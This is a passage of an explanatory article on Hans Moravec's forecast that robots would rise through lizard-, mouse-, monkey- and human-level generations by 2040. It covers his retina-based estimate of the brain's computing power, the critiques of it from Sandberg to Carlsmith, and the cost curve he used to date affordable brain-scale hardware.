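# Hans Moravec's forecast of robot generations rising to human intelligence and beyond

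## Hans Moravec and his forecast in outline

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who forecast that robots would match human intelligence around 2040 and overtake it by 2050. He thought robots performed badly mainly because their computers were far too slow. Since computers were getting faster at a fairly steady rate, he thought one could estimate when robots would acquire the abilities of progressively more intelligent animals. He described four generations of general-purpose robots, comparable in turn to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. His argument about computer speed goes back to a 1976 essay. The best-known version of the forecast dates from 1999, and he was still adjusting it in the early 2000s.

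### Slow robot vision and the shortage of computing power

Moravec was born in 1948 and built his first robot at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. For his doctorate at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on the Stanford Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table that carried a television camera and was steered by a large computer elsewhere. By 1980 the Cart could map obstacles and drive around them, but it took five hours to cover 30 metres. In *Robots*, a talk from 2000, Moravec compared its performance to a slug's. In 1980 he also helped found the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he went on to direct the Mobile Robot Laboratory. He later co-founded Seegrid, a company whose industrial vehicles navigate by camera.

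The Cart was slow because its computer took so long to process images. In the preface to his book *Robot* (1998), Moravec recalled that each camera image had about a million points, and that the Stanford computer needed seconds to go through every point once, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes to judge depth. Human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford laboratory, believed that existing computers were adequate and lacked only the right programs. Moravec's experience with vision persuaded him otherwise. In a later account, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he wrote that if the laboratory's mainframe could not manage basic stereo vision in real time, it was even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system.

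McCarthy's position was reasonable if one looked only at programs that reasoned. These proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well as college freshmen, on the same computers that took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec took the contrast as a sign that seeing and moving require much more computation than it seems to the animals that do them well. Other writers have since given the name Moravec's paradox to the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are comparatively easy for computers, while tasks people do without thinking are hard for computers.

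### Units and terms

Moravec usually measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. A 1,000-MIPS computer carries out a billion instructions a second, and the 100 million MIPS that Moravec eventually assigned to the human brain, by comparing the retina with computer vision programs, comes to 100 trillion, or 10^14. Engineers today more often count FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which are arithmetic operations on numbers that may be very large, very small or fractional. The two units are good enough for comparing orders of magnitude but not for much finer comparisons, because some instructions do no arithmetic, while a single instruction on a modern chip can trigger many floating-point operations. Moravec used "instructions", "computations" and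 "operations" more or less interchangeably.

The forecast also depends on exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at a regular interval. If computer speed doubles every *d* years, after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Twenty doublings take 40 years if speed doubles every two years, 30 years if it doubles every eighteen months, and 20 years if it doubles every year.

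In his 1999 *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec estimated that price-performance, the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys, had doubled every two years before 1980, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. He judged that a typical personal computer was still a million times too weak to perform like a human brain, and that "at the present pace" the gap would close in 30 or 40 years. Doubling every year would close it in 20 years, so he was allowing for a slower pace than that of the 1990s.

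Moravec's forecast centres on the universal robot, a mass-produced mobile robot that can run many different application programs for physical tasks, as a personal computer does for tasks with data. Single-purpose machines, such as an industrial arm that spot-welds car bodies or a robot vacuum cleaner, do not qualify, although Moravec expected robot vacuum cleaners to come first. In the fourth chapter of *Robot* he described a small domestic vacuum cleaner with a 1,000-MIPS computer, whose more intelligent successors would take on further jobs until a universal robot appeared.

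### The texts from 1976 to 1999

Moravec's *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) contains the core of his argument about hardware. He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system, and that the falling price of electronics could close the gap in roughly ten years if engineers linked very large numbers of small processors together. He also argued that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, since it had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals. He liked to compare the problem to building aircraft. Flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" with a weak engine, but "with enough power anything will fly", and designers can refine the wings once the aircraft is flying.

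Moravec's 1976 essay already ranks animals by their number of neurons. He reckoned that a thousand neurons are enough for a slug or a worm, a million for the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, and a billion for vision with images, and that animals near human intelligence have about a hundred billion. He did not match these steps to robots or dates. In 1978 the magazine *Analog* printed a version for general readers, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, in which he complained that the shortage of computing power was distorting research and that his colleagues had stopped talking about it.

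In *Mind Children* (1988), his first book, Moravec replaced the ten-year crash programme with a long extrapolation. He now estimated the brain's computing power at ten trillion operations per second and expected a $10,000 personal computer to reach humanlike performance in forty years, or about 2028. The book opens with a looser forecast, quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1988), that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years".

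Moravec seems to have introduced his dated ladder of animals in the early 1990s, building on ideas already in *Mind Children* (1988). The Kirkus Reviews notice of *Mind Children* describes a plan to build robots from the bottom up, adding software for conditioning, feeling and imagery. These are recognisably abilities that Moravec later gave to his second and third generations, but the notice mentions no numbered generations or dated sequence of animals. Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, attributed the "coming four generations of robots" to a draft he had seen of the book Moravec was planning for 1994. From *Mind Children* he took the rising curve of computing power and a date of 2040 for machines that equal or exceed human intellect.

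Moravec set out this sequence in *The Universal Robot* (1991). He gave each of four stages its own decade, starting with a "dumb" robot with the brain power of a reptile from 2000 to 2010, followed by robots that learn, robots that imagine and robots that reason, with the last stage ending in 2040. Only the reptile stage had a definite computing requirement for the robot, a billion operations per second. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec kept the same decades and specified the processing power of all four generations.

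Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) treated the hardware more carefully. He argued that the performance of AI programs tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster machines, and predicted that cheap computers would have the hardware needed to match the brain in the 2020s. He now put the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, ten times his earlier estimate.

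Moravec's second book, *Robot* (1999), combined that estimate with the four generations. *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article that condensed the result, is the version people usually quote. Scientific American reissued it in 2008 with newer computer speeds but kept the original dates of 2010 and 2040.

### The four generations and their dates

The table compares the figures from the 1999 article with the earlier ones. The 1991 and 1994 texts give the same decades but label the animals more broadly, as reptile, mammal, primate and human.

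| Generation | Animal (1999) | MIPS (1999) | Date (1999) | MIPS (1994) | Decade (1991 and 1994) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | 1,000 | 2000–2010 |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | about 2020 (inferred) | 30,000 | 2010–2020 |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | about 2030 (inferred) | 1 million | 2020–2030 |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | 2040 | 30 million | 2030–2040 |

In the article, Moravec gave dates only for the lizard and human generations. In the preface to *Robot*, he wrote that universal robots would exist by 2010 and that each of the four generations would span a decade, which implies about 2020 for the mouse and about 2030 for the monkey.

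Moravec obtained evenly spaced generations by matching each animal's brain to a rising curve of computer power. The matching is loose, since the 1999 figures rise by a factor of 20, then 50, then 20 again. The spacing does not reflect how long evolution took. As Moravec noted in the same preface, our ancestors needed 300 million years to get from tiny early chordates, no more complex than insects, to something like a lizard, another 150 million to become mouselike, 70 million more to become monkeylike and a final 50 million to become human.

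Moravec allowed 30 years for computing power to increase 20,000-fold, from lizard to human level. That is a little over 14 doublings, or one about every 25 months. His forecast therefore required only roughly the rate of improvement he gave for the decades before 1980, not the yearly doubling of the 1990s. He was still wary of the timing, and called his schedule "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

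### Three events that readers confuse

A date from Moravec can refer to any of three things. The first is brain-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer fast enough to do a brain's work if someone has written the programs. Moravec predicted this for the 2020s in his 1998 paper, and a person could accept that prediction while doubting that anyone will know what to run on the machine.

Moravec forecast human-level robots, working machines that match people in perception, movement and reasoning together, for 2040. That is ten to twenty years after he expected the necessary hardware, which leaves time for a great deal of programming. He expected the simulation software for the monkey generation alone to occupy thousands of people. But he did not always distinguish the hardware from the robot. In the preface to *Robot*, he combined them in a single forecast of "humanlike competence in thousand-dollar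 computers in forty years".

In the 1999 article, Moravec was sure that fourth-generation robots, once properly educated, would outperform humans in any intellectual or physical area, and he expected robot intelligence to surpass ours "well before 2050". In the publisher's summary of *Robot*, machines reach human level by 2040 and surpass people by 2050. In the line printed under the article's headline, however, robots only start to rival human intelligence by 2050, which is later than anything Moravec argued for in the article itself.

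### The argument as five premises

This section lays out Moravec's argument in order. He did not number his premises, and he defended some at much greater length than others.

1. **A brain's work can be priced in computation.** There is some number of instructions per second at which a computer, suitably programmed, could do what a given nervous system does. This assumes that minds arise entirely from physical processes and that a computer can simulate those processes. Moravec saw no good evidence against either assumption, though he allowed that "brilliant people" could disagree.

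2. **That amount of computation becomes cheap on a predictable schedule.** Moravec extended the historical trend in price-performance forward until it met his estimate for the brain. With the first premise, this gives a date for brain-equivalent hardware. It gives no date for a robot.

3. **Ability follows computation.** Once the hardware is fast enough, researchers find the programs within a reasonable time. Moravec's main evidence came from the 1990s. AI researchers had worked for decades on machines of around 1 MIPS, but by 1997 personal computers exceeded 100 MIPS, and, as Moravec observed in the third chapter of *Robot*, machines were suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. He also stated what would prove him wrong: some animal or human skill that still eluded robots after their computers had matched the whole brain. The step from hardware to robots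 rests on this premise, so a critic can grant the first two in full and still reject 2040.

4. **Robots climb in the order in which animals evolved.** Perception and movement come first, then learning, then imagination and finally abstract reasoning. Moravec thought robots would cover the route about ten million times faster than evolution had. The intermediate dates depend on this premise, but the final one does not, at least not directly. Machines could acquire the same abilities in a different order and still reach human level on time.

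5. **Something greater than human ability follows human level.** Moravec saw no reason for progress to stop at the human mark. Computers would go on getting faster, and fourth-generation robots would be able to do research and engineering, including the design of their own successors. He allowed decades for the climb from insect-like robots to human level, and ten years at most for the step beyond it.

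## How much computing power equals a brain

To predict from the rise in computer speeds when machines would match the brain, Moravec had to estimate the brain's computing power in the same units. He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and his robot vision programs did some of the same work. He estimated how many instructions per second a computer would need to match the retina, then scaled that number up to the size of the brain. His comparisons of robots with lizards, mice and monkeys also depend on this retina estimate.

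### The retina estimate step by step

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries signals from its own small patch of the image. In his 1999 article, Moravec treated each patch as a detector of motion and of edges, the boundaries between light and dark. He allowed ten detections per patch per second. People can notice flicker at higher rates, but Moravec had put this down to special circuits in his 1976 essay. A program can find an edge by comparing the brightness of a point with the average around it, and in his experience efficient code needed at least 100 instructions to do so. This gives the retina's worth in computation:

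1,000,000 patches × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec then used weight to scale up from the retina's 1,000 MIPS to the whole brain. The retina is half a millimetre thick, but most of it consists of light-sensing cells, so he counted only the tenth of a millimetre that processes the image. He estimated that this circuitry weighs 0.02 gram. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, which gives 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

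Several of these inputs could easily have been different. If Moravec had counted the retina's full thickness, the tissue would have weighed about five times as much and his estimate for the brain would have been about 15 million MIPS. In *Robots, After All*, a 2003 version, he raised the number of instructions per detection to "a few hundred". That change alone would at least double the total, yet he still arrived at almost 100 million MIPS. He called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

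In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) meant his figure of 100 million MIPS for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, whatever the individual cells are doing. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it is only 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. He admitted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. In these terms, Moravec estimated the computing power needed for a simulation.

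### How the figure grew a hundredfold

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^14 in the 1990s, mostly because he changed how he calculated it.

In 1976, Moravec measured a machine's power by how many states it could reach in a given time. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its power is log2(N)/t bits per second. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and that each can change a thousand times a second. Such a system can reach 2^(40 billion) states within a millisecond, so its power is 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 4 × 10^13 bits per second.

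He did the same for the PDP-10, the mainframe at the Stanford laboratory. It executed about a million instructions a second, and each choice of instruction and memory location was worth 27 bits, for a total of 27 million bits per second. He assumed that the order of the instructions makes no difference to the result, so he subtracted 18.5 million, leaving 8.5 million. The brain's advantage is then nearly five million to one, though he gave it as about a million. A million computers each running a million instructions a second would together run 10^12 instructions a second, which Moravec gave in 2004 as his first estimate.

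The 1976 essay also includes a rougher comparison based on vision. Moravec supposed that the visual system applies about a thousand successive operations to each of a million points, ten times a second. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million points, so matching the visual system would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He lowered this estimate to 100,000 because a computer would not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

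By the mid-1980s, while preparing *Mind Children*, Moravec was using an estimate of a billion operations per second for the retina. He scaled it up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 for the brain. The neuron counts he gave in the 1990s, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, differ by a factor of only 1,000 and would give 10^12. His 1988 figure of 10^13 requires a factor of 10,000, and he does not explain the difference in his 2004 account. For *Robot* he scaled by volume instead. He estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, was 100,000 times as large as the retina, which raised the total to 10^14.

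Moravec preferred volume partly because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In reply to Hanson (1998) and other critics in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, he added an argument from evolution. Two small neurons require the same materials and energy as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should favour the most computation per cubic centimetre, however many cells that takes. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, might do the work of fifty neurons with fewer connections.

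This argument is sensible, but it assumes that evolution has packed computation about equally tightly into all nervous tissue. The tenfold rise of the 1990s came from a change in the multiplier, not from any new measurement of what brains compute. Moravec kept the retina at 1,000 MIPS.

### Animals on the same scale

If a 1,500-gram human brain is equivalent to 75 million MIPS, each gram of nervous tissue is equivalent to 50,000 MIPS. At that rate, a guppy's brain, which weighs about 0.01 gram, would equal 500 MIPS, while Moravec's estimate was about 1,000. A goldfish's 0.1-gram brain would equal 5,000 MIPS, the same figure he gave for the lizard in his first robot generation. His 5 million MIPS for the monkey corresponds to about 100 grams of brain.

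The mouse fits Moravec's conversion less well. He told one of his 1998 critics that a human brain is only 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, which gives 100,000 MIPS for the mouse. But a rat's brain weighs about a gram, which converts to 50,000 MIPS, and a mouse's is smaller. By his own conversion, the second generation has at least twice the computing power it needs.

For insects, Moravec went back to counting neurons, although he thought neuron counts a poor guide to computation and had rated the human brain by volume. A housefly has about 100,000 neurons, which at 1,000 instructions per neuron per second makes 100 MIPS. He concluded that Navlab, a self-driving vehicle with a computer of about that speed, had mental power similar to a housefly's.

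An error in the retina figure would change the estimates for all the animals by the same factor. If the retina were worth 10,000 MIPS, matching a guppy, mouse, monkey or human would take ten times as much computing power, and every generation of robots would arrive late by the same number of years, as long as computers kept improving at a steady rate.

### The memory and chess cross-checks

In one of two checks that did not start from the retina, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from its memory. He assumed that most of the brain's memory is in its synapses and that each synapse holds about one byte, so a hundred trillion synapses hold 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes. Computers had usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so a computer with that much memory would be expected to run at about 100 million MIPS, the same figure he got from the retina.

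The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because there is no strong reason why a brain should follow the rule of one megabyte per MIPS. A computer that follows it takes about a second to run through its memory, and Moravec thought customers had kept to this ratio because it suits people. He listed exceptions himself, including video processors, which have far more speed for their memory, and time-lapse security cameras, which have far less.

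Moravec's figure of one byte per synapse was also a guess, although it has held up fairly well. Anders Sandberg, one of the 1998 commentators, wrote that experience with modelling seemed to support it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's memory at about 10^15 bytes, ten times Moravec's total. At one megabyte per MIPS, that would imply a billion MIPS. The memory check is therefore accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

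Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, also compared the brain with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's specialised chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Since the two players were nearly equal, he reasoned that Kasparov would have to apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth. He found this plausible for Kasparov, but for hardly anyone else.

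This is weak evidence, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. Moravec got the fraction of one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the brain estimate he wanted to check. If the brain's computing power were a billion MIPS, the fraction would be about one in three hundred, which seems no less plausible for a game that brains did not evolve to play.

Moravec's earlier figures suggest that chess may use only a small part of the brain's computing power. According to *Natural Language Processing* (1996), he had estimated that grandmaster chess takes 10,000 MIPS and the whole brain 10 million, a thousand times as much. At most, the match is evidence against brain estimates far below 3 million MIPS, and only if Kasparov needed at least as much computation as the machine to choose his moves.

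### The objections of 1998

Sandberg, who later wrote a roadmap for brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, thought Moravec's brain estimates "fairly robust" overall but doubted that the retina is typical of brain tissue. The retina is highly optimised, does a fairly stereotyped job and has to be flat. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and might have much more computing power for its size.

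Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical, and replied that he would use another structure if he had convincing computer equivalents for one. He thought it was unclear whether using the retina made his figure for the brain too high or too low. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average nervous tissue, which would make the figure too high. But evolution may also have found better designs in the rest of the brain, where tissue does not need to be transparent, and the figure would then be too low.

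Sandberg also tried to correct the scaling, but he got the direction wrong. He pointed out that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times larger by neuron count. He concluded that 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But this ratio is smaller than the one Moravec used, so it gives a lower total, 1 to 10 million MIPS. If neurons are the right measure, Moravec's figure is 10 to 100 times too large. Moravec defended the use of volume in his reply and did not mention the error.

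A separate calculation by Sandberg gives a figure a hundred times Moravec's. He assumed that the cortex's 30 billion neurons form columns of about 100 neurons, each representing a single state, which makes roughly 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons fire) per second along each link, the cortex handles 10^16 events per second. At one instruction per event, that is 10^10 MIPS.

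Moravec replied that switching events are a poor measure of computation, because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful work. "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it," he wrote. The objection was reasonable, although his own 1976 estimate had counted the same kind of event.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses the V100 graphics chip as an example. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10^19 operations per second. That is 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10^14 operations per second.

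Paul Hughes, another commentator, objected that Moravec treated neurons as simple switches and ignored the structure inside them. He argued that if microtubules, protein filaments that form part of a cell's internal skeleton, play a vital role in the brain's computation, Moravec's estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold. Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational neuroscience, replied that he saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything, and noted that all complex cells have them, not only neurons.

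Moravec's more general answer was that his comparison began with the whole retina, so it already included the work of everything inside the retina's cells, unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects". This answers the objection as Hughes put it, since hidden machinery in a neuron doesn't raise the estimate of computing power if the retina's output stays the same. It leaves open whether the retina outputs anything besides edges and motion.

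### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith considers Moravec's estimate of a billion calculations per second for the retina incomplete at the least, because neuroscientists have found that the retina can also anticipate motion, signal when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapt to different levels of light, and suppress vision during rapid eye movements.

Carlsmith wrote his report for the research funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how much computation would be enough to perform any task the brain can perform, given the right software, which may be more than the minimum needed. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares the problem to studying an old bridge to estimate how many bricks a new one needs. Learning that 100,000 bricks are enough doesn't show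 that 50,000 would be too few.

To see whether newer models of the retina would change the estimate, Carlsmith looked at artificial neural networks that predict the firing of ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve. One network, trained on salamander retinas, uses about 20 billion floating-point operations to predict one second of one cell's output. When it predicts 2,500 cells together, it uses far fewer, about 10^7 operations per second for each cell. Carlsmith roughly estimates that a whole human retina would require 10^13 to 10^14 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

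Scaling up from the retina to the brain adds more uncertainty. Carlsmith finds that the brain is between 1,000 and a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure then gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, and the neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 falls within the lower range. Carlsmith gives the higher range little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires. They also leave out much of what a retina does, including its adaptation to light.

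Carlsmith relies mainly on counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, a lower rate than many earlier estimates assumed. At that rate, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. If each takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations to process, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Deciding when each neuron fires would take a similar amount of computation under various simple models of the cell, and Carlsmith expects learning to fit within the same range.

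Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. This broadly favours Moravec's estimate of 10^14, which is only a tenth of Carlsmith's figure, because Carlsmith found the arguments for smaller numbers stronger than those for larger ones. One such argument is that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways, so a program might not need to model every cell. But Carlsmith cannot show that 10^14 is enough, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

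The best evidence Carlsmith reports for a much higher figure updates Hughes's objection. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues tried to imitate a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron with an artificial neural network. The network needed seven layers and takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run, which would come to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. A much smaller network was enough when they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model. The researchers thought a smaller network might also be found for the full neuron, and Carlsmith was reluctant to put much weight on one new result. Moravec's reply to Hughes also applies here, since a program need not predict every spike to do a brain's work.

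### Other estimates up to 2026

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published figures, found estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS. Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap concerns brain emulation, and its figures grow with the amount of biology included: 10^18 FLOPS for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the cells' detailed electrical behaviour, and 10^25 if the model also includes their chemistry. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose question was closer to Moravec's, compared AI programs with parts of the brain that do similar tasks and concluded that 10^15 FLOPS exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

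Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's computing power at between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, hundreds to thousands of times Moravec's figure. It assumes 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time a neuron fires, and a maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second. Carlsmith's average rate is one firing a second or less, so much of the gap comes from using peak rather than average activity.

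Other recent authors mostly borrow their figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number and raises it to about 3 × 10^16 because the brain is so efficient, give or take a factor of 100. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* draws on other reviews, gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 and chooses 10^16, but warns that the question has "no canonical answer". The clustering around 10^15 and 10^16 is therefore weaker evidence than independent measurements would be.

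Raw speed may also matter less than memory and the links between processors, which Zanichelli and colleagues report are now the greater limits on simulations of mammalian brains. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the brain's memory. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

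### What an error costs in years

Because computing power grows exponentially, an error in the brain figure changes the forecast date fairly little. If the true requirement is k times Moravec's, and computing power doubles every d years, the hardware arrives d × log2(k) years late. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, which take 3.3 years if power doubles every year and 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. The table applies this formula to figures from the estimates above.

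| Operations per second needed | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Change in date, doubling every year | Change in date, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | one tenth | 3 years earlier | 7 years earlier |
| 10^15 | 10 times | 3 years later | 7 years later |
| 10^16 | 100 times | 7 years later | 13 years later |
| 10^17 | 1,000 times | 10 years later | 20 years later |
| 10^18 | 10,000 times | 13 years later | 27 years later |
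| 10^22 | 100 million times | 27 years later | 53 years later |

Moravec's 1999 schedule, which has a doubling about every 25 months, is close to the right-hand column. On that schedule, the hardware for the human generation would arrive in about 2047 instead of 2040 if it needs Carlsmith's 10^15, and in about 2061 if it needs 10^17, the top of his main range. If it needs 10^22, for a detailed emulation, it would arrive near the end of the century.

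Moravec made a similar tenfold correction when he switched from neurons to volume as the basis for his estimate. This should have delayed his forecast by three to seven years, but faster progress in the 1990s made up for it, and he still expected a $1,000 computer to reach the larger figure by about 2030.

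## When computing power on the scale of a brain becomes affordable

To turn his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second into a date, Moravec needed to know how fast computing was getting cheaper, and how cheap it would have to be before people used a brain's worth of it in one machine. He took the rate from the history of computers. The price, about $1,000, was his own judgement about economics, and it adds decades to the forecast.

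### The cost curve

Moravec's chart *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), from *Robot*, plots 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 by how many MIPS $1,000 bought. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Moravec's points curve upwards because the doubling time was getting shorter.

From 1900 to 1940, mechanical and electromechanical calculators became a thousand times faster than a person working by hand. From 1940 to 1980, the amount of computing a given sum could buy rose a millionfold, doubling about every two years. The doubling time then shortened to one year, which cut the time for a thousandfold gain from 20 years to 10.

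Moravec attributed the acceleration to competition and automation. Microcomputers had created a mass market, and engineers were using computers to design the next computers. The time needed to bring a new generation to market fell from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months. The machines of the 1990s also lie closer together on the chart than earlier ones. He thought this was probably because poor-value computers no longer survived for long.

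The economist William Nordhaus studied the same history independently in *The Progress of Computing* (2002). He found that computing performance, adjusted for inflation or wages, had improved by a factor of one trillion to five trillion since 1900, or 30 to 35% a year. He found much less progress than Moravec before the Second World War, perhaps a factor of ten in a century. If so, nearly all the improvement came after 1940, with performance doubling about every 20 months. Moravec's doubling times for 1940 to 1997 average almost exactly the same. The two disagree about mechanical calculators, but this hardly affects Moravec's forecast, which extends the electronic part of the curve.

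### Why Moravec expected chips to keep shrinking

Moravec expected the curve to continue because components were still getting smaller. Smaller components switch faster and use less energy, and more of them fit in the same space. Engineers had already gone from gears to electrical contacts, then to thumb-sized vacuum tubes, fly-sized transistors and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on a single chip.

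Moravec knew that experts had predicted the end of this process before. In the mid-1970s a chip held about ten thousand components, with details as small as 3 micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Experienced engineers warned that components would soon contain too few impurity atoms to behave consistently, that chips would overheat, and that stray radiation would erase their memory. Manufacturers solved these problems with shorter-wavelength light, lower voltages, better insulators and more precise ways of implanting impurities. Many of these solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and Moravec argued that a way can be found when there is enough financial incentive.

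Similar warnings appeared in 1996. A new chip factory was about to cost a billion dollars, and circuit features were approaching 0.1 micrometres. Transistors would soon be so small that electrons would leak out by quantum tunnelling, crossing barriers that would stop them in classical physics. Moravec replied that factories were expensive because the market was huge and competitive, and that cheaper plants could make the same chips in smaller quantities at a higher price per chip. He also thought the industry already had replacements for the ordinary transistor in single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which exploit the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they shrink. At about 0.01 micrometres, they should work at room temperature with more than a thousand times the density of 1998 circuits.

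Moravec expected existing chipmaking techniques to last another decade, by which time a single chip with several processors would exceed 100,000 MIPS. Quantum components would then gradually take over, and home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He did not think humanlike robots would need molecular circuits or quantum computers. He was right that chips would keep improving as their features shrank well below 0.1 micrometres, but manufacturers achieved this by redesigning the ordinary transistor, which the quantum components he described have not replaced.

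### The $1,000 brain

In 1998 the most powerful experimental supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec thought they were within a factor of a hundred of the power needed to match a human mind, and expected their successors ten years later to be more than powerful enough. But he did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when real ones were plentiful and inexpensive, and physicists needed such computers for simulations that nothing else could run. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000".

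Affordability explains most of the gap between Moravec's two dates for brain-equivalent hardware, about 2008 for supercomputers and before 2030 for home computers. A price drop from $20 million to $1,000 is a factor of 20,000, or 14.3 doublings in price-performance. That takes 14 years if price-performance doubles every year and 29 years if it doubles every two. Moravec expected that brain-equivalent hardware would exist for roughly two decades but be used for other purposes.

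Moravec made a similar comparison for mobile robots in *Robots, After All*. A robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. He concluded that doing the early research on supercomputers would have been pointless, even though it might have advanced the field sooner.

By this standard, $1,000 is a very demanding threshold. A computer at that price would pay for itself after 100 hours of $10-an-hour work. A person working 2,000 hours a year at that wage earns $20,000, so an employer could spend 20 times Moravec's figure on the computer and recover the money within a year. Brain-equivalent hardware would fall to $20,000 about 4.3 doublings, or four to nine years, before it fell to $1,000. A robot also needs a body, electricity and repairs, so the real gap in time would be smaller, but Moravec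 did not work out these costs.

The low figure made more sense given how little money AI researchers had. Moravec recalled that they used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. By the 1990s, much of the work ran on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. After three decades of shrinking budgets, he had little reason to expect anyone to pay for supercomputers again.

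### Villa's proposal to buy the power early

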